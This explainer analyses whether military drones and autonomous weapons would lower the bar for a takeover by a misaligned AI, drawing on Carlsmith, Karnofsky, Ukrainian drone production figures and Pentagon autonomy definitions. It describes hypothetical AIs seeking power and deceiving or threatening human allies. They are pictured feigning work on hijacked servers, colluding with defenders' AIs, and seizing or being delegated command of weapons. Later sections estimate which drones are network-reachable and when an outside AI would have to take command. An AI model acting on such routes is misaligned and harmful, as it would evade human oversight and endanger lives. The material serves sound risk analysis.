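# Drones and autonomous weapons as a means of physical force for a misaligned AI

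## The physical barrier to AI takeover and the argument that drones lower it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will and humans cannot take it back. Researchers who worry about this mostly have in mind misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Any takeover would be hard because AI is software. A program can send messages, move money and write other programs, but it cannot by itself physically stop a technician from cutting the power to the building it runs in.

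The physical barrier to AI takeover is that software has no body and needs machines or people to act for it. An actuator is any device that turns a software command into physical action, such as a motor, valve or electric lock. For a takeover, the important actuators are machines that carry weapons or could easily carry them.

Writers on takeover have usually assumed that the AI would have to overcome this barrier largely on its own. In *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, posted on the online forum LessWrong on 11 August 2026, Khursheed and Turner argue that militaries are handing over the physical force an AI would otherwise have to seize. Armies are buying drones by the million and adding weapons that can choose their own targets, and both take orders electronically. If Khursheed and Turner are right, the barrier could fall even without improvements in AI itself.

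### Misaligned goals and the use of force

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, calls behaviour "misaligned" only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. This excludes plain incompetence. In Carlsmith's example, a share-trading program loses money because it misjudged a price. Nobody intended the loss, but it isn't misalignment, because the program's objective was still the one its designer wanted. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. He concedes that he has no rigorous test for telling misalignment from incompetence and doubts that the line will always be sharp.

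The distinction matters a good deal for weapons because they go wrong in so many ordinary ways. A drone whose software mistakes a tractor for a tank has malfunctioned and may kill people, but no AI has gained any power. A government's use of an obedient drone force against its neighbours or its own citizens isn't an AI takeover either, though it may well be the nearer danger. In its discussion of nuclear war, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that many AI researchers worry less about AI agents deciding to end humanity than about people, nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries. Khursheed and Turner are concerned instead with a force that no longer answers to any human.

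Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a misaligned AI that plans ahead and understands its situation would have a reason to gain power whatever its ultimate goal. If people threatened to switch it off or competed with it for resources, coercing or killing them might be useful to it, even if it didn't hate them. He also allows that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly while it continues to seek power in other ways. Such a system might not use weapons.

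Whether AI systems will acquire such goals is a separate and much-disputed question. The argument about drones concerns what a misaligned AI could do if one existed.

### How earlier accounts supply the force

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, from the feasibility of building capable, planning AI systems to existential catastrophe. He put the probability that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Physical force bears on his fifth premise, that some AI power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He treats going from seeking power to getting it as difficult. He says success depends on both the AI's capability and the strength of the opposition, and he expects the opposition to improve, partly with the help of other AI systems.

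He then goes through the factors that would decide the matter, two of which involve drones. Under automated infrastructure, he lists weapons systems and drones alongside factories, vehicles and electrical grids, and says a misaligned AI would find all of these much easier to control than infrastructure that needs human input and labour. He adds that much more of the world may be automated by the time such an AI exists. Under destructive capacity, he lists weaponized drones and robots, along with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as possible means of disempowering people by destruction or threat.

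Other entries on Carlsmith's list suggest that force may be harder to get or less necessary. An AI that lacked advanced weapons could try to develop them, but that can take laboratories, workers, physical experiments and much time, and large facilities are hard to hide. He also expects weapons systems to be closely monitored, so an AI may struggle to gain access to them unnoticed, even if they are easy to control after that. And an AI's main route to power could be largely peaceful, he says, such as providing goods and services that people value. In his account, force is therefore one of several means, and how much of it an AI could get depends on how far humans have automated their arsenals, which Carlsmith, writing in 2021, did not try to predict.

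Force is more central in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He sets aside why AI systems would turn on humanity and asks only whether they would win if they did. He defines defeat as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so a takeover without coercion does not count.

Karnofsky starts from an older version of the case, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that version, an AI vastly more intelligent than any human overcomes the physical barrier by inventing weapons that are quick and cheap to build and strong enough to overpower human militaries. The argument depends heavily on that invention, but Karnofsky thinks the danger remains without it. He tries to show this with AIs that are only about as capable as people but extremely numerous.

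The numbers come from a calculation whose assumptions place the first human-level AI around 2036. If training the system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second, the computing power that trained it could run copies for a combined 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. Karnofsky presents the figures as a simplified illustration, and the argument depends only on their rough size.

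But Karnofsky recognizes that none of those copies can pick up a rifle. If the AIs openly made trouble, humans could attack or shut down the sites that house most of the servers. So the AIs need what he calls a headquarters, property where they can safely run servers and factories and build military equipment. To get one, they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises, and have them rent servers and buy land with money earned on financial markets. Or they might exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to do the company's work while doing something else. The AIs go on the offensive only once the headquarters has grown enough that humans hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

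This programme is long, and the AI would be vulnerable to attack for most of it. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a similar plan, in which an AI first rules one country through human puppets. It argues that the AI would be most vulnerable to outside attack while building its robots, many of which would have to be humanoid to operate machinery made for human hands.

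In 2022, Karnofsky suggested that AIs might use weapons they did not build. If AIs are in wide enough use, he writes, they might already be operating many drones and other military equipment, and it could then be fairly straightforward for them to defend a piece of territory. He also imagines AIs at the headquarters looking for ways to take control of human weapons. He thinks this might work if they greatly outnumbered the humans in cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs that were supposed to be helping those humans. He considers AI-operated drones likely, but his case does not strictly require them or any other weapons the AIs did not build.

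In some accounts of AI takeover, weapons hardly affect the outcome. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, named after the malware that fed false information to Iranian technicians at the Natanz nuclear site, describes an AI that already runs nearly everything and controls what people see on their screens. The AI could then kill people with military drones or a virus, but the choice makes little difference because humanity has already been deceived into losing its power. On this view, an AI could use drones to finish a takeover, but a shortage of drones would not prevent one.

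### Seizure and delegation

Khursheed and Turner make Karnofsky's shortcut central to their argument. If militaries already own the machines, the AI can skip the factory, the hidden workforce and much of the period when it has plans but no protection, though it still has to gain command of the machines.

An AI could get command of weapons by seizure or by delegation. In a seizure, it breaks into the systems that control them. In delegation, a military gives it authority over weapons or access to them as part of the military's ordinary work. The same distinction appears in discussions of nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if militaries integrated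 AI models into the decision-making chain (delegation) or if AI models gained unauthorized access (seizure). The conclusion about nuclear safeguards does not carry over to drones.

The two routes need different defences. Encryption and isolated networks may stop an intruder, but they don't stop a system that holds valid credentials because an officer issued them. Defending against the delegation route requires knowing what the AI's goals are, limiting what it may do, or having people check its orders before any weapon fires.

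Carlsmith argues that it will be difficult to know an AI's goals, because a system with suitable long-term aims of its own would have an incentive to behave well in testing so that it gets deployed. He also argues that people might deploy it despite their doubts. In his analogy, scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which produce excellent vaccines and military strategies for whoever rewards them properly. Some governments and firms will use the chimpanzees despite the risk, and those that refuse will fall behind. He was writing about AI in general, but this competitive pressure is easiest to picture between armies.

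Delegation to AI comes in degrees, and its mild forms look harmless. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a US military targeting system in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, turns intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. A human officer reviews the recommended targets and either authorizes a strike or passes the file up for approval. Claude has no authority to launch a strike, but it has a kind of access because it shapes what the officer reads.

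The two routes can also combine, since an AI with legitimate access to one military network might use it to break into another. The AIs Karnofsky mentions, which help human defenders while coordinating with the attackers, are an example.

### The premises and the capability threshold

Part of the attraction of the argument is that it is specific. Sceptics have long complained that takeover stories are vague at the point where software is supposed to overpower people. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI risk council, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments of this general kind are science fiction and do not hold water. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible AI development, is on the other side of the question and admits in the same report that specific scenarios are very difficult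 to convey. An argument about drones at least names machines that exist, and so it is possible to check it piece by piece. It has four premises:

1. A takeover needs physical force. This would be false if an AI could gain lasting power over people without being able to coerce them, for instance by making itself indispensable to their economies.
2. Militaries hold a large and growing stock of weapons that obey software. This would be false if most of the machines needed a person's hands for every flight and every strike, so that no electronic order alone could put them to use.
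3. A misaligned AI could come to command enough of these weapons, by seizure or by delegation. This would be false if secure links, separate networks and human approval kept any AI, or any group of AIs acting together, from directing more than a small fraction of them.
4. That force would accomplish what a takeover needs. This would be false if the weapons could kill a great many people and still leave the survivors able to regroup, cut off the supply of batteries and munitions, and shut the AI down.

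The conclusion is that drones lower the capability threshold, which is the minimum capability an AI would need to succeed at a takeover, given how the world is arranged at the time.

The third and fourth premises depend on each other, because how many weapons are "enough" depends on what the AI has to do with them. Defeating every military on Earth would take an enormous force and a way to keep it supplied. Defending one site while other copies of the AI earned money and recruited allies might take far less. Karnofsky's shortcut involves this smaller task, with drones protecting the headquarters while the rest of his plan still has to work. Showing that drones could not conquer the world therefore doesn't refute this version of the argument, but its defenders still have to explain how the AI would accomplish the rest of the takeover.

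The definition of the threshold refers to the arrangement of the world because capability alone does not determine who wins. Carlsmith notes that the real-world power an AI gains from a skill can change dramatically as technology and society change. Skill at breaking into networks gives an AI little physical force if those networks control only spreadsheets, but much more if they control armed aircraft. Carlsmith is also sceptical that anyone will find a single level of capability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. His doubt is reasonable, since an AI may be brilliant at hacking and poor at persuasion. The threshold is better thought of as a boundary through many combinations of skills than as a point on one scale.

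Even with that simplification made, the conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone. Imagine that capability does lie on one scale, and let c(r) be the least capability with which an AI could complete a takeover by route r. The threshold T is then the lowest of these values:

T = min c(r), taken over all the routes open at the time.

A new route lowers T only if it is easier than the easiest existing route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiting human allies takes a capability of 70 and inventing new weapons takes 90, so T is 70. If commandeering drones takes 60, T drops to 60. If it takes 80, T stays at 70 even if all four premises are true, because any AI able to commandeer the drones could already have won by recruiting people. Drones that loyal forces still control also strengthen the opposition, which could raise the capability that the other routes require.

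The argument applies mainly to AIs that could not already take over easily. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith notes that the classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and by many different paths. For an AI that strong, a stock of drones is one more option among many and hardly changes its prospects. A weaker AI faces real trade-offs in deciding whether to seek power, since an attempt might fail and lead humans to shut it down. A supply of ready weapons could give it a route that works and make an attempt look worth the risk.

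## What the war in Ukraine has put into service

The second premise of the argument is that militaries hold a large and growing stock of weapons controlled by software. Most of the evidence for this comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, which both armies now fight largely with drones. These uncrewed machines vary widely. Some fly for a few minutes while others cross a thousand kilometres, and some need much more human handling than others before they can do harm.

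### The main classes

Most figures in the table come from KSE Institute (2025), a report from the Kyiv School of Economics, and Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews. The price of an FPV (first-person view) drone comes from PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War*, and the price of a sea drone comes from Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost*.

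| Class | Range | Payload | Price | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | About 10 km, more for some models | One small explosive charge | Up to $1,000 | Pilot watching live video |
| Bomber drone | Usually 15–20 km, at most 40–60 km | Up to 15 kg | About $20,000 | Operator, by radio or satellite |
| Interceptor | Over 30 km for the newest models | Small charge | $800–5,000 | Operator watching live video, with some automatic guidance |
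| Long-range strike drone | 300–2,000 km | 8–250 kg | $35,000–200,000 (Russian models) | Route planned before launch |
| Sea drone | Much of the Black Sea | Explosives, machine guns or missiles | About $300,000 (Magura V5) | Operator, by satellite |
| Ground robot | Short trips near the front | Supplies, mines or machine guns | Varies across more than 280 models | Remote operator |

FPV drones were developed from the racing drones that Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers began loading with munitions in 2022. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and can circle a vehicle and strike its weakest point. Each pilot flies one drone at a time, and before each flight somebody has to connect the battery, fit the charge and carry the drone to a launch point. LSE (2026), a report on drone training from the London School of Economics, cites an estimate that the pilot's skill,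 experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. Some newer models can finish the attack by themselves once the pilot has picked a target, but they need the same preparation on the ground.

Bomber drones are larger and reusable. A bomber hovers over a shelter, drops several munitions one at a time, and returns to its crew to be reloaded. It may carry a total of 100 kg in a single night. Crews also use bombers to lay mines and to deliver food and ammunition to soldiers whom trucks can't reach.

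Interceptors are small, fast drones used to bring down other drones. Radar finds the target and a trained operator flies the interceptor into it, at more than 300 km/h in the latest models. Armies like interceptors because they are cheap, while a conventional air-defence missile costs between $400,000 and $1 million, often far more than the drone it destroys.

Since 2025 Ukrainians have also used the term "middle strike" for a class of drones, mostly winged, that hit targets about 20 to 200 km away, typically with a warhead of a few kilograms. RSIS (2026), an analysis from a Singapore research school, cites 130 strikes by these drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

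A long-range strike drone works more like a cheap cruise missile. People do much of the work before launch, plotting a route around hills and air defences that the drone can then follow without a pilot. One of Molloy's interviewees thought this planning mattered more than the drone itself. Russia relies on the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, and increasingly on the jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5. According to LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026), the Geran-5 carries a 90 kg warhead up to 950 km.

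Sea drones are uncrewed boats that are few and expensive. Ukraine used them to drive the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, according to KSE Institute.

Ground robots mainly haul supplies and evacuate the wounded, though some carry guns. One Ukrainian brigade uses them to move several dozen tonnes a week. Zelensky said ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to Portal Obronny, a Polish defence site. They are the least dependable of the machines. PoliticsGeo reports that they get stuck in mud, lose contact with their operators and hit mines. Commanders send them anyway because they would otherwise have to send soldiers.

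Machines have taken over much of the infantry's work, but they have needed a large new workforce. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front held increasingly by machines and the skeleton crews that control them. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia's separate drone force has 101,000 soldiers and that Russia wants 165,500 by the end of 2026. Even if Russia built 7 million FPV drones this year, a force of 165,500 would have only about 42 per soldier, or less than one a week. Many of these soldiers will be mechanics, drivers and planners, but the drones depend on them too. Kirichenko (2025) reports the military analyst Michael Kofman's view that even very advanced drones and robots will need people to repair, maintain and redeploy them.

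### Conflicting production figures

According to Molloy, Ukraine had seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and more than 500 making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. Estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of about two.

The highest production figure comes from Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, who said in July that the country now manufactures 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). But in 2025 KSE Institute had already given 10 million as the number Ukraine's factories could make in a year, and Zelensky may have been citing that capacity rather than actual output.

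Other Ukrainian officials give somewhat lower numbers. *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now serving in the army, expects Ukraine to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers and interceptors. The country's security council puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, and Portal Obronny describes a plan for more than 7 million drones of all kinds.

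TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* cites more cautious estimates from unnamed independent analysts, who put output at about 4 million air and sea drones in 2025 and expect 5 to 6 million in 2026.

Drone use offers a rough check on the production figures. UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted about 2 million verified drone hits between January and 17 November 2026. At that pace, a full year would bring about 2.3 million. Kirichenko puts the accuracy of FPV strikes at 30–50% without AI guidance and around 80% with it. If those rates held for every class of drone, Ukraine would use between 2.8 and 7.6 million drones in the year. The true number would be lower because some bombers are reusable, but production would exceed use because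 of training losses and growing reserves. The check can't settle the dispute, but it fits the analysts' 5 to 6 million better than 10 million.

The figures for Russia vary even more. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to build over 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, but TechRadar attributes an estimate of only 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year to Ukrainian intelligence. Denis Manturov, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of the arms industry, claims the industry can supply more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year according to Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi*. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, Russia to impress and Ukraine to win aid. The low estimate may be old, since it matches Vladimir Putin's statement that Russian troops received over 1.5 million drones in 2024.

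Long-range drones are far fewer. Zelensky said in August that Ukraine was averaging 300 a day and wanted 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) treats these as production figures, but Zelensky's words could also refer to launches, which the French analyst Clément Molin had put at 237 a day in April.

In the same month, Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 5,800 Geran drones a month, roughly half of them jet-powered. The numbers appear to be rising. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports an intelligence estimate that Russia's drone order for 2026 exceeds 100,000. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, according to *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena,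 2026).

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes a statement about purchases by the ministry's procurement agency, not total production. Compared with the same months of 2025, the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones and received almost 3.7 times as many. Deliveries to one buyer can rise because factories make more drones, because the buyer has more foreign money, or because it takes over purchases that charities used to make. The 370% figure is also doubtful, since growth to 3.7 times the old level is a rise of 270%.

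### From annual output to stock

An AI trying to take over could use only the drones that exist on the day it acts. In wartime that is far fewer than a year's production, because an FPV or long-range drone normally flies once and armies use most of them within weeks.

As long as an army uses drones about as fast as it receives them, its stock S follows from annual output P and the average number of days d that a drone waits between factory and use:

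S = P × d / 365

With Zelensky's figure of 10 million drones a year and an assumed wait of 30 days, the stock S is 10,000,000 × 30 / 365, or about 820,000 drones. S is proportional to both inputs, so a wait of two weeks gives about 380,000 and a wait of 90 days about 2.5 million. If the wait is 30 days but production is 5.5 million a year, the middle of the analysts' range, the stock is about 450,000.

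Thirty days of output is a guess for the stock of FPV drones, but it is close to the figure for the Geran, the only class with a published stock. Russia held about 6,200 Gerans in August 2026, slightly more than a month's output, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited by LB.ua. Russia's pattern of launches fits a small reserve. It launches 150 to 200 a day while it saves up, then sends 600 to 1,000 in one raid, which can use up a sixth of the stock. LB.ua also rejects a claim that Russia could accumulate 80,000 by the end of the year. An open-source analyst interviewed by the site doubts that production will pass 200 a day in 2026, and at that rate building 80,000 would take 400 days, even if Russia launched none.

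If both countries hold the same 30 days' supply, their combined stock is between about 0.6 and 1.4 million drones. The low figure is based on 5.5 million a year for Ukraine and 1.5 million for Russia, and the high figure on 10 million and 7 million.

If factories kept making 10 million drones a year after a ceasefire, the drones would accumulate instead of being used, and after one year Ukraine would have about twelve times its wartime stock. Some of them would soon be out of date against an enemy able to jam them. Molloy describes changes to the radio frequencies, circuit boards and software of FPV drones within a single year. Still, a country that stores the drones it buys could end up with a larger stock than one that builds many more but uses them.

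### Purchases beyond Ukraine and Russia

The United States is now accumulating drones in this way. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched Drone Dominance, a $1 billion program to buy small one-way attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets. The original plan was to buy about 340,000 over two years as the price fell from $5,000 to $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. A later U.S. Department of War statement gave less ambitious targets of more than 200,000 drones by 2027 and a price of about $3,000 each.

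The Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones in the first round of its Drone Dominance Program. After the second round, in September 2026, it planned to buy about 60,000 more from the winners, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the largest orders reflect the rankings, with 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, two Californian start-ups. Neros won with a model that can fly itself to a target its operator has selected.

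The two rounds total 90,000 drones, which Ukraine produces in about six days even by the analysts' estimate. Prices have not clearly started to fall either. The third phase budgets at least $450 million for about 60,000 drones, with an option for 40,000 more, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Plans $450 Million Buy For Drone Dominance's 'More Complex' Phase 3*. That is $7,500 per drone if the money covers only the basic order.

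The US Army can also buy drones faster than it can train people to fly them. MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* reports that in September the Army had fielded 10,000 drones and was distributing another 30,000, enough to equip every squad, but still had to qualify pilots at squad level.

Some large totals for American drone deliveries include few attack drones. In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East. According to Yeni Şafak's *Pentagon delivers 'massive surge' of drones to US Middle East forces*, over 24,000 of these were defences against drones, while only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones and about 100 were sea drones.

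Much of the growth in Europe's drone production comes from supplying Ukraine or working with its firms. Britain has promised Ukraine at least 120,000 drones for 2026, and Germany and Italy have said they want to build drones jointly with Ukrainian companies. Russia's defence ministry has published addresses in twelve countries, from Britain to Turkey and Israel, where it says companies make drones or parts for Ukraine. Ukraine has also begun to sell abroad. It opened arms exports in April 2026 and has ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar that cover drones and pilot training, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy*.

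China produces about 2 million drones a year, according to the usual estimate cited by TechRadar, and the great majority are cheap civilian models. Civilian technology is also used in war. Ukraine built its first FPV drones from hobby equipment, and its soldiers still depend heavily on the Mavic, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI. China has more influence over the supply of parts than of finished drones. RUSI (2025), a paper from a British defence institute, describes Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors as ubiquitous and China as dominant in the magnets the motors need. A drone force without access to those parts would have trouble replacing its losses.

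The number of countries with armed drones has also risen. Molloy gives three in 2010, more than 40 by 2024 and 118 today. The sharp rise in the last two years is probably partly due to different ways of counting, but almost any army can afford drones at these prices.

### Drones within reach of a network

An AI with only electronic access cannot use a drone that is switched off. At any moment, most of the estimated 820,000 drones would be in factories, depots, vans and dugouts. Many would still be in their boxes, without a connected battery or an explosive charge, and somebody has to unpack and arm each one.

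Hit counts allow a rough estimate of how many drones are switched on at once. Ukraine verified about 257,000 hits in October 2026, or 8,300 a day. At the accuracy rates used above, that would take between 10,000 and 28,000 flights a day. If each drone is on for an hour, which is generous for a small multicopter, then between about 430 and 1,150 strike drones are on at an average moment, or roughly 0.05% to 0.14% of the 820,000. Interceptors, reconnaissance drones and drones waiting in ambush would add to the total, but five times as many would still be under 1%.

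Even a drone in flight may be impossible to command from far away. Most FPV drones receive commands by radio from a pilot within a few kilometres, or through a fibre-optic cable connected only to that pilot. But Molloy reports that a growing number of drones carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, which let an operator steer them or correct their course over the internet. Sea drones and some bombers use satellite links such as Starlink. The drones most open to remote command are therefore mostly the larger, more expensive ones, and most of the FPV drones that account for the headline totals are out of reach.

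Ukraine's drone crews are networked more closely than the drones themselves. According to Kirichenko, the Ukrainian non-profit OCHI gathers video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews in one system. The system does not fly the drones, but it shows how much of the force already uses shared software.

The share of drones that a misaligned AI could use might grow quickly if armies stopped relying on people to launch each one. KSE Institute reports that Ukrainian developers are working on automated systems to launch and coordinate several interceptors at once. If armies kept attack drones charged, armed and connected in similar launchers, an electronic order could launch them without anyone touching them.

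## How much the weapon decides, and where an outside AI could take command

If a drone needs a pilot to steer it into a tank, an AI would have to do the pilot's job, using the same live video. But if the drone can find and hit a tank by itself, one order sent over a network might be enough. The argument about takeover therefore depends on how much weapons can already do by themselves and on who can send them orders.

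### The US definition and its edges

Most public debate uses the Pentagon's terms. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in American weapons, defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack, and engaging means attacking. A weapon that doesn't wait for approval still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, an arrangement usually called having a human on the loop.

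A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Its software may do nearly everything else, including spotting possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and steering. This arrangement is roughly what "human in the loop" means.

The line between the two categories depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the software is or how far the weapon travels alone. A fire-and-forget missile receives no guidance from its crew after launch, but it is semi-autonomous because the crew chose the target. A drone with terminal guidance, which steers itself over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, is also semi-autonomous. A remotely piloted drone, which a person steers by video all the way, has even less autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists munitions that an operator guides manually among the weapons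 the directive does not cover, and a plain FPV drone would seem to be one of these munitions.

As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the directive, but the directive defines an operator as a person. An AI is therefore not an operator, so if it picks a target and sends it to a drone, which then attacks, no operator has selected that target, even though the drone only followed an instruction.

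In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for keeping the categories and tightening them. One weak spot is the rule that an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. Suppose a brigade sends drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person or the software selected those tanks.

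Another difficulty is that armies often use less autonomy than their weapons have. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each strike. The US text allows for this, because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what their users intend. For a takeover, what the weapon can do matters more. An AI in command of the Altius would have no reason to respect the intentions of the drone's owners, so only a restriction it could not remove would hold it back.

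### Three hard cases

In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider interviews Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. One of Horowitz's examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that warships carry against incoming missiles. When too many missiles arrive at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that selects and fires at them. This makes the Phalanx an autonomous weapon under the US definition, of the kind with a human on the loop. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, mostly with fixed rules and no machine learning. The Pentagon exempts supervised defences like the Phalanx from the special review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they protect crewed ships or bases and fire at objects, not people.

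The label "autonomous weapon" is a poor guide to danger. The Phalanx can choose targets by itself, but it is bolted to a ship and defends only the space around it. An AI could do much more with a fleet of remotely piloted aircraft, which are not autonomous weapons.

A radar-seeking missile is harder to classify. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker and homes in on the radar it detects. Horowitz calls it semi-autonomous, although nobody supervises it after launch and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons covers such missiles if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew fires the missile. If the crew knows only that there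 are radars somewhere in the area and lets the weapon look for one, the weapon selects the target. Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy radars, was arguably autonomous for this reason, according to Just Security.

The last case is a drone whose pilot picks a target before software flies the final few hundred metres. It is semi-autonomous as long as it keeps to that target. But Horowitz says that some Ukrainian drones may carry a library of permitted target types. If such a drone lost sight of the tank its pilot had chosen and went after a different one, it would have selected a target itself and become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The same hardware can operate either way, depending on what may be a few lines of code.

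### How terminal guidance works

Armies wanted terminal guidance, which lets a drone finish an attack without a signal from its pilot, because of jamming. A jammer broadcasts on the drone's frequencies with much more power, so the pilot loses the video or the controls. *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields* (Kirichenko, 2024) reports that Ukrainian pilots could lose their signal within a mile of flying. Switching quickly between frequencies helps, but Russian software can learn to predict the pattern.

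The equipment is simple, a small computer added to a drone that already has a camera. The computer runs an object-recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures of vehicles, people and other objects. In each video frame, the model draws a box around each object it recognizes and gives it a label and a confidence score. A pilot in a Ukrainian special unit told Kirichenko in 2024 that these additions cost his team as little as $100 to $200 per drone. Fedir Martynov, who works for the Ukrainian maker TAF Drones, said the main shortage was footage to train the models on, such as tanks in motion and soldiers under different conditions.

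The pilot flies towards the target and locks on to it. A tracking program then searches each new frame for the same object, which gets larger and may turn as the drone approaches. The computer converts the object's position in the image into an angle. If the image is W pixels wide, the camera's field of view is φ and the target is x pixels from the centre, the target lies at an angle θ from the direction in which the camera points:

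θ = arctan[(2x / W) × tan(φ / 2)]

Once a drone has locked onto a target, onboard software can use its camera to steer the final approach without an operator. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and the software can correct its course many times a second. An outside AI that wanted to choose the target would therefore need to take command before this stage, or be able to override the onboard software during it.

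All of this happens inside the drone, so a jammer can't interrupt it. Smoke, trees or a similar vehicle nearby can still make the tracker lose its target or follow the wrong one. If the link has gone, the person who locked on can no longer call off the attack.

### Autonomous strikes and swarms in the war

The best-supported reports from Ukraine concern drones that finish an attack after a person has chosen the target. The Bumblebee, a drone supplied by companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, works this way, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritize targets within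 those groups. The software had some choice, but within limits that people had set minutes earlier.

Claims of more autonomy are harder to confirm. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that can stay over an area and look for a target). It reportedly finds, selects and attacks targets without an operator. Ukraine can examine a crashed V2U to learn what its software can do, but not how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets. Analysts had a similar problem with the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya. A 2021 UN report described these drones hunting retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

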